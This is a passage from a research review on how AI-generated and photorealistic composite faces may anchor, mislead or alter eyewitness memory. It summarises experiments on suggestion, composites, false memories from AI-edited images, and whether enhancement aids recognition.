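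In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) came closest to separating the two. They gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper, most with a label reading "same person" or "different people". One group believed that a computer had made these decisions, another believed that a person had, and a third saw no labels. For each labelled pair, half the volunteers who saw labels got the right one and half got the wrong one. The analysis covered 343 people.

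When pairs were labelled "same person", volunteers judged 72 per cent of the matching pairs and 25 per cent of the non-matching pairs to be the same person. When the label was "different people", these figures fell to 66 and 17 per cent. The effect was nearly identical whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). This fits anchoring better than automation bias, since the label did not have to come from a machine to influence volunteers, but they may also have been deferring to anyone who had already decided.

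The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer called them the same person, but did not make volunteers worse at telling matching from non-matching pairs. Average accuracy hardly changed because half the labels were right. A department that looked only at its reviewers' overall accuracy could therefore miss this kind of bias.

Telling reviewers to ignore the first answer may not stop them from relying on it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which people followed a made-up algorithm's labels even when the researchers had told them not to. As the title indicates, people also rely more on the system when they have to hurry.

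People seem to rely most on someone else's answer when their own evidence is weak. In Carragher and Hancock's last experiment, the system's answers changed people's judgements more on hard pairs of faces than on easy ones. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm's answers had more influence when masks hid part of the faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). By that reasoning, a generated face should anchor a witness whose memory has faded more strongly than it anchors a witness who saw the offender an hour ago.

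None of these experiments measured that, because the participants could see both faces throughout. They were like an artist who can check a rendering against the drawing. A witness has only a memory to check against, so the influence on witnesses could be considerably stronger. The first answer in these experiments was also a word or a number, not a lifelike face.

A fairly simple experiment could directly measure how much the starting face influences the corrected one. Volunteers would see a man and return the next day to correct a generated picture of him. Half would start with a nose 34 millimetres wide and half with one 40 millimetres wide, in otherwise identical faces. If the finished noses averaged 37.0 and 39.4 millimetres, 2.4 of the original 6 millimetres of difference would remain, so the starting face would have a weight of 0.4. Telling some volunteers that an artist had made the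 starting face, and others that AI had, would show whether the weight was greater when people believed it was made by AI.

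## How seeing a generated face can change a witness's memory

In the nose example, the witness kept remembering a nose 42 millimetres wide, however often they looked at a narrower one. Real memories may be less stable, and a witness who studies a wrong face may later remember parts of it as the offender's. Psychologists call this "suggestion", a change in what someone remembers or reports because of information they encountered after the event.

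Suggestion is a more serious problem for review than anchoring. An anchored witness who stops at 39.6 millimetres still remembers 42, so a fresh start could recover the right width. If seeing the picture during the memory check has changed the memory itself, the witness will honestly confirm the wrong width, and the check has nothing else to rely on.

### How a later detail gets into a memory

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question said the cars had "smashed into" each other than when it said "hit". In a second experiment, people who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many hundreds of experiments that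 followed, in which people watch an event, are given false information about it and later report the false detail as their own memory.

A common explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the process of working out where a remembered detail came from. A witness who remembers a scar may have seen it on the offender, in the picture or in both. If the origin isn't clear, people tend to go by how familiar the detail feels. Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020), in *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, point out that a composite may feel more familiar than the offender's face because the witness saw it more recently and may have seen it many times.

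Researchers disagree about whether the false detail replaces the original memory or competes with it. This matters to police because a warning can help only if some of the original memory is left. In one meta-analysis that Loftus and colleagues cite, warning people after they had encountered the false information reduced its effect by nearly half. The results ranged from no benefit to complete protection, but on average some of the original memory evidently survives.

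Suggestion is more likely to change a witness's memory when a lot of time has passed since the event, partly because people whose memory has faded are less likely to notice that the new information conflicts with it. Witnesses also rely on noticing such conflicts to catch errors in a generated face, such as a wrong nose. The errors they miss are therefore probably the ones most likely to enter their memory.

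Repetition adds to the effect. In an experiment with a film of a burglary and a car chase, people accepted false details more often when they had encountered them three times rather than once. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, also found that people judged repeated images more credible than new ones, whether genuine or AI-generated. They measured belief in the images, not memory of an event, but a witness who has come to believe a picture has less reason to question it.

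The nose example can include this kind of change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each look at a picture moves the remembered width a tenth of the way towards the width shown. A witness who remembers 42 millimetres and sees a nose of 36 will then remember 41.4. If the artist widens the nose after every look, and the picture has the same weight of 0.4 as before, the gap soon closes and the remembered width settles at about 41. But a witness who sees the uncorrected picture ten times, on flyers and in the news, will end up remembering:

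36 + 6 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 38.1 millimetres

Memory probably doesn't shift this smoothly, but the example suggests that a wrong picture may do more harm after publication than during editing, because by then nobody is correcting it.

### Seeing a picture made from another witness's account

When a crime has several witnesses, often only one helps to make the composite, and the others may see it once the police publish it. Fiona Jenkins and Graham Davies tested how seeing a composite affects memory in 1985, in two experiments that Sporer and colleagues describe. Participants watched a film of a classroom intruder or a shoplifter and then saw a Photofit composite of him. Some composites were accurate. In others the researchers had added a moustache or changed the hair, for instance from straight to curly.

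People who saw an altered composite tended to include the false moustache or hair in their own descriptions of the man, while those who saw an accurate composite or none did not. The second experiment also included a lineup of 12 people, three of whom had the misleading feature. Among those who had seen an accurate composite or none, 39.7 per cent picked the offender and nobody picked any of those three. Among those who had seen an altered composite, 12 per cent picked the offender and 41 per cent picked one of the three.

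Sporer and colleagues found ten experiments with lineups or similar tests. Four were by Jenkins (later Gibling) and Davies, two by Franzen and Sporer, and two by Dekle. Each of these eight included at least one composite that was misleading or looked more like someone else. The other two, an experiment by Wells, Charman and Olson in *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance* (2005) and an unpublished one by Kempen, used ordinary composites made by other volunteers. The table gives the results when the offender was present.

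| Experiment | Picked offender: no composite or a good one | Picked offender: misleading or ordinary composite | Picked lookalike: no composite or a good one | Picked lookalike: misleading composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Davies, 1985 | 39.7% | 12.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Davies and Jenkins, 1985, first | 57.5% | 39.5% | – | 25.5% |
| Davies and Jenkins, 1985, second | 32.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 30.0% |
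| Gibling and Davies, 1988 | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Franzen and Sporer, 1994, first | 38.9% | 56.0% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Franzen and Sporer, 1994, second | 49.2% | 50.0% | 5.1% | 13.3% |
| Dekle, 2006, lineup | 45.0% | 39.0% | – | – |
| Dekle, 2006, one face only | 55.5% | 42.0% | – | – |
| Wells and colleagues, 2005 | 84.0% | 44.0% | – | – |
| Kempen, 2009 | 65.1% | 36.8% | – | – |

Experiments have had mixed results on whether a bad composite makes people miss the offender. Dekle found no significant effect despite a large sample, and in Franzen and Sporer's first experiment, people did better after the misleading composite, although that difference could be due to chance. The results for lookalikes are more consistent. In all five experiments with a comparison figure, more people picked the lookalike after seeing the misleading composite.

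Lineups without the offender matter most for an innocent suspect, but very few researchers have tested them. A misleading composite raised the share of people who picked the lookalike from 2 to 16 per cent in Franzen and Sporer's first experiment, and from about 12 to 40 per cent in their second. Each comparison involved fewer than 100 people. Dekle again found no significant effect.

People who saw a composite in the experiment by Wells and colleagues often made a different mistake, which was to pick nobody. Half of them did so, compared with 10 per cent of those who had seen no composite, while 6 per cent of each group picked a filler. They may have noticed that the composite didn't match their memory and begun to doubt the memory. That is still harmful, because the police lose a correct identification, but it is less alarming than a witness remembering the wrong man.

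Sporer and colleagues conclude that good composites had positive effects or none, though most of the results they describe show no difference from seeing no composite. This finding is of little use to a police department, which can't tell a good composite from a bad one until it knows who the offender is.

Many of the reports in the review left out basic figures, so Sporer and colleagues could not combine them in a formal meta-analysis. None of the experiments used a modern composite program. A false moustache is a much larger error than a slightly narrow nose, so it is more likely to change a description but also easier for an attentive witness to reject.

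The composite affected some witnesses less than others. In the first follow-up by Davies and Jenkins, people who saw the offender for 140 seconds picked up fewer errors from the composite than people in the earlier study who saw him for 50 seconds. In the second follow-up, people who answered questions about his features before seeing the composite were less affected by it, so it helps to record a witness's memory before showing them any picture. A guided interview with slides of the crime scene also reduced the effect but did not remove it.

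These findings weaken the safeguard of asking a second witness whether the AI-rendered composite looks right. If the second witness has already seen the composite on a flyer or the local news, their agreement is not independent. Suppose the model gives the offender a moustache that he doesn't have, and the first witness doesn't notice the error. A second witness who has seen the image may then describe a man with a moustache, and detectives would have two witnesses supporting a detail that the software added.

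### Seeing a photograph of the wrong man

Photofit faces look like collages, so experiments with real photographs may be a better guide to the effect of a lifelike picture. In *Digital Detectives*, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021) studied witnesses who look for the offender on social media before the police show them a lineup. Their 285 participants watched a 30-second film of a man stealing a handbag. Some then searched a mock social network that included the thief's profile, some searched one with a lookalike's profile instead, and the rest did something else. All of them saw a lineup a week later.

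When the lineup contained the thief, about 45 per cent of the people who had seen his profile picked him, as did about 45 per cent of those who had not searched. Only 11 per cent of those who had seen the lookalike online picked the thief, and more than half said he wasn't there. When the lineup contained the lookalike instead, having seen him online did not significantly increase the number of wrong picks. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the wrong face can make witnesses less likely to identify the right one, but it does not show that it makes them accuse the man they saw online. The experiment used only one thief and one lookalike, so the size of the effect may depend on those two faces.

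In *Does presenting perpetrator and innocent suspect faces from different facial angles* (Deering, Colloff and colleagues, 2024), 2,051 participants watched a 17-second film of a theft. A minute later they saw a news report with a photograph of an innocent man, which said police had arrested him because he looked like the culprit. After another minute they saw a lineup. When it included the innocent man but not the thief, 12 to 14 per cent of the people who had seen the thief from the front picked the innocent man, compared with about half of those who had seen the thief only in profile.

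Of the 502 people in the two profile groups, 249 wrongly picked the man from the news, and only 15 picked any of the five fillers. Some of that preference probably had nothing to do with the news, because the researchers had chosen the man who looked most like the thief. No group took the test without seeing the report, so the effect of the news can't be separated from that of the resemblance. People who saw the thief in profile also saw the lineup in profile, so the result combines a poor view of the crime with a harder test. Still, it is consistent with the other evidence that weak memories are the easiest to mislead.

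Both experiments are relevant to the photographs of real people that IdentiFace shows a witness during editing. If one of those people later appears in a lineup, he may seem familiar because the witness saw his photograph at the police station.

### Helping to make the picture

Wells and colleagues found worse damage to memory when witnesses helped to make a composite, perhaps because they spend much longer with it. Volunteers looked at a photograph of a face for three minutes, and some of them built a composite of it a few minutes later. Two days after that, everyone tried to pick the face from a lineup. Only 10 per cent of those who had built a composite succeeded, compared with 84 per cent of those who had not.

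Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021) calculate the odds ratio as 47 to 1 in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?* In a second experiment, which used a filmed crime, building a composite also made people less likely to identify the offender, but it did not make them more likely to pick an innocent person when he was absent. In 2009, Wisconsin's attorney general warned in a draft model policy that making a composite can damage a witness's ability to identify the offender.

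Most other researchers have not found such an effect. Tredoux and colleagues combined 23 studies with 2,276 participants and found no significant harm from making a composite, whether or not the offender was in the lineup. They found weak evidence that people who had made a composite picked fewer innocent people from lineups that included the offender. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis found that making a composite helped.

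Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, ran one of the most realistic of these experiments. Their 245 participants watched a film of a theft and came back about two days later to describe the thief. A third then left, while the others made a composite with a trained operator, using either E-FIT, which works feature by feature, or EFIT-V, which has the witness choose among whole faces. The lineup came about 20 days later.

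| | Description only | E-FIT | EFIT-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender present: picked him | 61% | 65% | 73% |
| Offender absent: picked someone innocent | 43% | 39% | 35% |

The people who had made composites did slightly better, but the differences could be due to chance. Each figure is based on only about 40 people, so the experiment could not have detected a change of ten points in either direction. Still, the results make it very unlikely that these conditions produce an effect as large as the one Wells and colleagues found.

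It also tested a worry about realism. Some psychologists had argued that a more realistic composite would interfere more, because it is more like the remembered face. EFIT-V's pictures look much more like photographs than E-FIT's, and people who knew the targets rated them as better likenesses, yet the witnesses who made them showed no sign of damage. (The witnesses were still poor judges of their own pictures. The E-FIT and EFIT-V groups together rated their composites 7.0 out of 10 on average, against 4.6 from people who knew the targets, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.19. That is well below the 0.46 that Davis and colleagues found with 26 adults.)

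One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is delay. In 2014, Davis's group used the same two programs as Pike and colleagues and found that making a composite improved later identification. Participants made the composites within half an hour of seeing the face and viewed the lineup at most 32 hours after that. Pike and colleagues think that making a composite is a kind of rehearsal whose benefit fades over the following weeks. That may well be right, but it can't explain the harm that Wells and colleagues found, because their delays were short too.

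The composite system may matter more. Wells and colleagues used FACES, a feature-based program, without experienced operators. They suspected that breaking a face into features had damaged memory of the whole face. E-FIT also works through one feature at a time, but it did not harm memory when a trained operator used it. At least one other group has reported a large negative effect with FACES, so the problem could lie in that program or in how people use it.

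A third possibility, which could explain only part of the results, is that building a composite makes witnesses cautious but leaves their memory intact. In the first experiment by Wells and colleagues, 58 per cent of the builders picked nobody, compared with 10 per cent of the people who had built nothing. Struggling to put a face together may make a witness less confident of recognising it. But only 10 per cent of the builders picked the right face, so the remaining 32 per cent must have picked a filler, compared with 6 per cent of the other group, and caution cannot explain that increase.

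Later attempts to repeat the experiment mostly suggest that its result was unusual. Sporer and colleagues report one in which participants saw the face for the same three minutes, and 98 per cent of those who made a composite and 100 per cent of those who did not picked the right person. The test was so easy that it could have missed a modest effect, but it would have shown a fall to 10 per cent. Overall, the evidence indicates that making a composite does not usually stop a witness from recognising the offender later.

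It is less clear that making a composite is safe for an innocent man who resembles it. Most studies in the meta-analysis did not separate him from the other innocent people in the lineup, so Tredoux and colleagues could not calculate how often witnesses picked him. In real cases, police often find the suspect because he looks like the composite. Three experiments came closer to this by varying how much the faces in the lineup resembled the witness's own composite. According to Pike and colleagues, all three found that the composite interfered with memory for the target. But the targets were also artificial faces, which may have made them unusually easy to confuse with the composites.

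### AI-edited pictures and false memories

Most research on composites predates generative AI. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies to measure how AI-altered pictures affect memory. Two hundred people looked through 24 photographs in two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set of images. One group saw the same photographs again. A second group saw the set with 12 photographs changed using Photoshop's AI, for example by making a bride smile or adding a military vehicle. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited ones.

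Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs. On the 12 questions that mattered, people who had seen the originals twice gave false answers 18.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 31.4 per cent for people who had seen the edited photographs and 38.7 per cent for those who had seen videos made from the edited photographs. People who had seen videos made from the unedited photographs gave false answers 23.7 per cent of the time, which was not significantly more often than people who had seen the originals twice.

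The edited photographs therefore added 12.5 percentage points to the rate of false memories, or about one and a half out of a possible 12. Most of the edits evidently didn't produce a false memory. But people who saw the edited videos rated their confidence in their false memories at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for people who saw only the originals.

Changes to people seemed to have a large effect. False answers about them rose from 19.0 to 41.8 per cent after participants saw the edited photographs. The edits changed details such as a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and one person's gender. The comparison was exploratory, though, and the percentages are all consistent with only three pictures per category, so a single striking edit could account for much of the rise.

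The second set of images was labeled as AI-enhanced, and the instructions had described it as a filtered version of the first, but people still made these errors. They could tell from the label that something might have changed, but not what. Goodyear's notice that its picture is AI-generated is just as general, so a second witness probably won't know from it which features to distrust.

No direct replication of this experiment appears to have been published. Related work mostly uses words instead of pictures. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested chatbots that interviewed witnesses and asked misleading questions, such as one about a gun when the witness had seen a knife. The chatbot misled people in 36.4 per cent of their responses, according to the MIT Media Lab, and the number of false memories was unchanged a week later. This suggests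 that false memories caused by AI can last, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues could not show because they tested people within minutes.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident. Two safeguards largely reduced the harm: having people actively look for errors in the report and showing them footage from a police officer's body camera. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team calls the protection partial.

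A witness could look for errors in a face in the same way, and it might help if the artist asked "what is wrong with this?" before asking whether it looks right. But a face is harder to check than a report. A reader can compare a written claim with a remembered fact, while a witness may sense that a face is wrong without knowing why. And when the offender is unknown, there is usually no record like the body camera footage to check the face against.

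AI may not make pictures more suggestive than older methods did. In a 2002 experiment, about half the participants came to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened after seeing a doctored photograph of it. Loftus and colleagues report that deepfakes can create false memories but are not clearly more effective than a convincing story or an ordinary doctored photograph. The main change is that anyone, including an artist who is only trying to finish a sketch, can now make a convincing picture in seconds.

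### How much of this applies to a generated face

A generated face differs from an edited photograph of a scene in ways that could make its effect on memory weaker or stronger. The edited photographs were near copies of pictures that people had just seen, so the two versions were easy to mix up. A witness saw the offender moving, in a particular light, and later sees a still portrait on a screen, so the two should be easier to keep apart. The witness also knows that the portrait is an attempt at a likeness and is looking for mistakes in it.

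Other differences make the witness more vulnerable. Participants in the editing experiment waited two minutes, whereas a witness may wait days and forget more. The participants also had no reason to look at the edited pictures again, while a witness may see the composite repeatedly on news sites. A generated face may also be easier to remember than a real one, if the result of Sulimani and colleagues' memory task holds for generated composites.

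The kind of error is also different. A question can easily test whether a witness remembers a bride smiling, but a nose that is 3 millimetres too narrow is harder to describe. Such an error could still change a witness's impression of the whole face, but none of these experiments measured that. The 12.5 points from the edited scenes and the 41 per cent from the false moustaches therefore can't be used as estimates for AI-rendered composites.

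The findings on seeing someone else's composite probably apply best to AI-generated images, since other witnesses would see an AI-rendered composite on a flyer just as they saw a Photofit. A moustache added in error is unlikely to become less suggestive because it looks more real. The size of the effect is unknown and may well be small when the errors are small.

The reassuring findings on making a composite apply less well to generated images. In those experiments, the witness chose or approved the features one by one, or picked whole faces over many rounds. The drawing stage in Goodyear is similar, and there is little reason to think it harms the witness's memory. But the rendering then adds details the witness never described, such as the shape of an ear or the lines around the mouth. For those details, the witness is in much the same position as someone looking at a composite made from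 another person's account, so a meta-analysis of people who built their own composites provides little evidence about how seeing them affects memory.

This also limits what a department can learn by asking the witness again. Suppose the witness approves the rendering on Monday and still thinks it is a good likeness a week later. The second approval does not necessarily confirm the first, because the witness now remembers both the person they saw and the rendering, and may be comparing the rendering with their memory of it.

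## How photorealism can be mistaken for accuracy

An image generator can turn a rough drawing into a face with pores, eyelashes and natural lighting. The added detail may make the whole face more convincing, even though it is no evidence that the nose, for example, is the right width. Psychologists would explain this by fluency, the ease with which people perceive something. People often can't tell why something feels easy to perceive, and they may take the ease as a sign that it is true, familiar or accurate.

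For generated faces, the argument is that a sharp, complete and average-looking face is easy to take in, this ease feels like recognition, and the reviewer then looks less carefully for faults. Researchers have studied parts of this chain separately, but nobody appears to have tested all of it on composites.

### From ease to belief

In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy ones true slightly more often. Ten years earlier, Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse had found a similar effect in memory. If they flashed a word too briefly for people to notice and then showed it normally, people were more likely to say, wrongly, that it had been on a list they had studied. If the flash was long enough to notice, people were less likely to make this mistake, presumably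 because they could attribute the word's familiarity to the flash.

That reversal matters for a labelled composite. A witness who knows that ChatGPT made the picture sharp may discount the sharpness, but only if they realise it is affecting their judgement.

The claim that people are less careful with things that are easy to process has the weakest evidence. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that 40 students did better on trick questions printed in a hard-to-read font, which suggested that the difficulty made them think harder. Later attempts to repeat this with thousands of people found no effect. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) cites research in which people found generated faces more trustworthy than real ones and were less likely to question their authenticity. That research may not apply to a witness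 in Goodyear, who already knows that the picture isn't a photograph.

There is better evidence that a picture can feel familiar for reasons unrelated to memory. *Have you really seen this illusory face before?* describes a memory test that included pictures of things that happen to look like faces. The more face-like a picture was, the more willing people were to say they had seen it before, but they were no better at telling old pictures from new ones. When two pictures were both new, people chose the face-like one more often than chance.

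AI-generated faces may have a similar effect. In the memory task by Sulimani and colleagues, 54 people looked at 32 faces, half of them AI-generated, and later had to pick which face in each of 32 pairs they had seen before.

| Face they had seen | Other face in the pair | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| Generated | Generated | 65.5% |
| Generated | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | Generated | 58.2% |

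The overall advantage for generated faces came entirely from the mixed pairs. When both faces were real or both were generated, people did better with the real ones. In the last row, they failed to pick the real face they had seen about 42 per cent of the time, mostly, it seems, because they chose a generated face they had never seen. People apparently tended to choose the generated face whether or not it was the right one. This weakens the idea that generated faces are easier to remember, and it suggests that a memory check, in which the witness has to decide whether a generated face is the one they saw, may be unreliable. However, the researchers did not measure fluency, and the faces were cropped and in black and white.

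If realism affects witnesses in this way, it could lower the catch rate without making them worse at judging faces. In an invented example, witnesses who see drawings flag 50 per cent of the wrong noses and 30 per cent of the correct ones. When they see photorealistic versions of the same faces, they flag 30 per cent of the wrong noses and 15 per cent of the correct ones. They distinguish wrong noses from correct ones about equally well (d′ is 0.52 for the drawings and 0.51 for the renderings), but they object less often, so more wrong noses reach the flyer. Realism could also make witnesses object more often, because a rendering shows details they can dispute, such as eye colour, that a pencil drawing leaves out.

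### Generated faces that pass for human

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) asked 124 White Americans to judge whether White faces were human or computer-generated. Half the faces came from StyleGAN2, which predates current diffusion models. Participants judged 65.9 per cent of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1 per cent of the real ones. Those who made the most errors on generated faces also tended to be the most confident.

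The researchers then had 610 other people, who did not know that any of the faces were generated, rate them on 14 qualities. Overall, they rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar and more attractive than the real ones, and less memorable.

People mistook generated faces for human largely because the faces looked well proportioned and familiar and were not memorable. Ratings of averageness made no difference once Miller and colleagues accounted for those qualities. The effect was limited to White faces. In earlier data that Miller and colleagues reanalysed, people judged about half of the non-White faces to be human, whether real or generated. StyleGAN2 was trained mostly on White faces, which may be why it was best at producing them.

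*Too good to be true*, the 2026 study of super-recognisers, also used StyleGAN2, according to the security company Bitdefender. Newer generators don't necessarily produce the same effect. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants judged about 74 per cent of the real faces and about 43 per cent of the generated faces to be real. They also thought the generated faces would stand out slightly more in a crowd (3.18 out of 5, against 3.05 for the real faces), the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found.

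Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, used software to mark 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and calculate how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and ethnic group. Generated faces were closer to that average than real faces, by about 11 per cent for Firefly and about 13 per cent for StyleGAN2. But more average faces were no harder to classify correctly as real or generated.

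The two findings on Firefly can both be right. The measurements covered the position of the features but not skin, hair or lighting, which may have made the faces stand out. The rating study also used only 20 generated faces. Neither study had a model render a particular person from a drawing, so they don't show how much ChatGPT shifts a suspect's face towards the average.

### What an average face loses

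Any pull toward typical faces would be a fault in a picture of a suspect, because people recognise each other by what is unusual. Psychologists often explain this with "face-space", an imaginary map in which similar faces lie close together. Typical faces cluster around the centre, so people easily confuse them. Distinctive faces are easier to remember because they lie further out, with few neighbours.

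Suppose the offender has a crooked nose and the model straightens it. The new face is closer to the average, so it resembles more men. Everyone in the room, including the witness, may think it looks better because it is better proportioned, but it lacks the feature the offender's colleagues would have recognised. A face like this can seem vaguely familiar to many people without identifying anyone. The composites that witnesses made after a week in Portch and colleagues' study seem to have had this problem.

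*Enhancing CCTV* reports that averaging several poor images of the same person considerably improved recognition, both by people and by software. Random faults differ from one image to the next and tend to cancel out, while a real feature such as a crooked nose appears in all of them and is preserved. Averaging one man's face with faces from the general population removes the crookedness.

### Better-looking pictures that people recognise no better

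*Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (Velan, Fontani and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether AI enhancement helps people recognise a face. The researchers used photographs of 30 world-famous people, including Angela Merkel and Tom Hanks. They shrank 14 of the faces to 20 × 20 pixels and 16 to 32 × 32, then enlarged each one eightfold, once with an AI model (SRFlow for the smaller faces, GLEAN for the larger) and once with bicubic interpolation, an ordinary method that calculates each new pixel from the ones around it and leaves the face blurred.

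Students, police officers and members of the public submitted 135 responses to an online form. The researchers discarded nine that were mostly blank or jokes. Each person saw 15 faces enlarged by AI and 15 enlarged by interpolation, never the same face twice, and typed the name of anyone they recognised.

The AI versions looked much better, but people recognised them no more often. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower than with interpolation, and the median was also lower at both sizes.

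That average hides large differences between faces. AI enhancement raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points and lowered recognition of Hillary Clinton by 25. Clinton's enhanced face had obvious faults and looked younger than she was. Tommy Lee Jones's result is more worrying for a reviewer because his enhanced face looked good, yet recognition fell by 14 points. Only a close side-by-side comparison with the interpolated version showed that the eyes and mouth had a different shape. Velan and colleagues suspect that the software had "normalised" the face and removed its distinctive features.

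The results for individual celebrities are imprecise because far more people completed one version of the form than the other, so only 30 people saw one of the two versions of each face. A gap of up to about 20 points, including the fall for Jones, could be due to chance. The average over all 30 faces is more reliable, although most people recognised the larger faces in either version, which left little room for improvement.

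Three of the four authors worked for Amped Software, which sells software for analysing forensic images and video. In a post announcing the study, Amped Software (2022) stressed that it did not then offer AI super-resolution, so a finding that AI enhancement doesn't help suited the company. The design seems fair, though, and the task is close to what police want from the public, which is to name faces they already know.

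No newer experiment appears to have repeated the test with people, and generators have improved greatly since. Software comparisons suggest that generated faces can still look realistic without closely resembling the real person. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) removed the lower half of 400 photographs of faces and had commercial models fill it in. They used software to score how similar each completed face was to the original. Two ordinary photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people scored 0.04. The completed faces scored 0.52 for Google's Gemini, 0.51 for Grok and 0.34 for ChatGPT.

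Half a face is an extreme case, but scores were also low when Gemini and ChatGPT removed real medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators. Gemini averaged 0.38 and ChatGPT 0.41, even though the senators' faces may well have been in the models' training data. When ChatGPT unmasked the same senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, and a person requesting a picture would have had no way of knowing where in that range it fell.

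Cooper and Farid ran these tests after a real misidentification. In January 2026, people online used Grok to remove the mask from an image of a federal immigration agent who had shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. They ran an image search on the resulting face and wrongly identified the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

*IQPFR* (2025) describes a face-restoration method that lets the user set a target quality score, with higher scores producing better-looking faces. The paper also warns that no method preserves identity perfectly and that the altered face could mislead someone trying to recognise the person. Appearance and likeness can still improve together. In *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, FASR++ beat other methods on both.

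### Confidence in very small faces

People can also be too confident about pictures that look bad. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 untrained people whether a clear mugshot and a low-resolution one showed the same man. Half of the 320 pairs showed the same man. Software had shrunk each low-resolution picture and enlarged it again by interpolation, without AI enhancement. The researchers measured resolution by the number of pixels between the pupils.

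| Pixels between the pupils | Accuracy | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% |

Accuracy fell by almost half while certainty hardly changed. However, Merino and colleagues calculated the certainty figures in the last column from people's answers, not from their own ratings of their confidence. They counted a plain "yes" or "no" as 1, "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0, so someone who answered "probably" every time would score 50 per cent.

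The 35.9 per cent accuracy at the lowest resolution can't be compared directly with guessing, because "unsure" apparently counted as a wrong answer. A certainty of 70.7 per cent means that people gave a definite answer on at least 70.7 per cent of the pairs, so those answers were right at most 35.9/70.7, or about 51 per cent, of the time. People usually gave a definite answer even though their answers were at best about as accurate as guesses.

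This experiment doesn't support the idea that people look less carefully at clear pictures. They spent about 5.8 seconds on the clearest pictures and 4.5 on the blurriest, perhaps because the blurriest had so little to examine. The experiment also shows that overconfidence doesn't depend on photorealism, so a department wouldn't eliminate it by banning AI enhancement.

Simply shrinking some of these pictures may help. In *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching*, Bindemann, Attard and colleagues (2013) found that people's accuracy was close to chance when a face was only eight blocks wide, but could improve when the pixelated face was shown smaller. Shrinking a picture makes the blocks less distracting and, unlike using a generator, adds no detail that could be wrong.

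### The case for a lifelike face

Goodyear argues that photorealism draws more attention, and that could outweigh some loss of likeness. Suppose ten people who know the offender notice a drawing, and 20 per cent of them recognise him, producing two correct calls. If 40 such people notice a rendering but only 10 per cent recognise him, it produces four. Many more people who know only someone similar would also notice the rendering, so wrong calls would probably rise too. No published experiment seems to have measured how much more attention a rendering attracts, and the surge of messages in April 2025 came from a single case.

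A lifelike face also suits facial recognition software, which compares photographs. *Convolutional Sketch Inversion* (2016) describes the closest thing to a direct test of sketches against photorealistic versions of them. A neural network turned sketches into photograph-like faces, and software tried to identify the people from the sketches and from the generated faces.

| Type of sketch | Identified from the sketch | Identified from the photorealistic version |
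|---|---|---|
| Line | 81.1% | 99.8% |
| Greyscale | 1.4% | 73.8% |
| Colour | 2.4% | 82.3% |

The gains are large, but as in the IdentiFace tests, the sketches were made from photographs of the people, not from a witness's memory. The results are also weak evidence about human viewers, who can recognise a friend in a drawing without first converting it into a photograph.

Research with human participants has not isolated the effect of style. *Contemporary composite techniques* (Frowd et al., 2005) compared artists' sketches with composites from several computer systems, but it used separate composites instead of showing one face in two styles, so any difference could come from the interview or the tool. In the 2015 analysis of 23 studies, EvoFIT's fairly photographic faces had the highest naming rate. But sketches did better than feature systems such as E-FIT, which assemble photographs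 of real features, so realism alone evidently doesn't decide whether people can name a composite.

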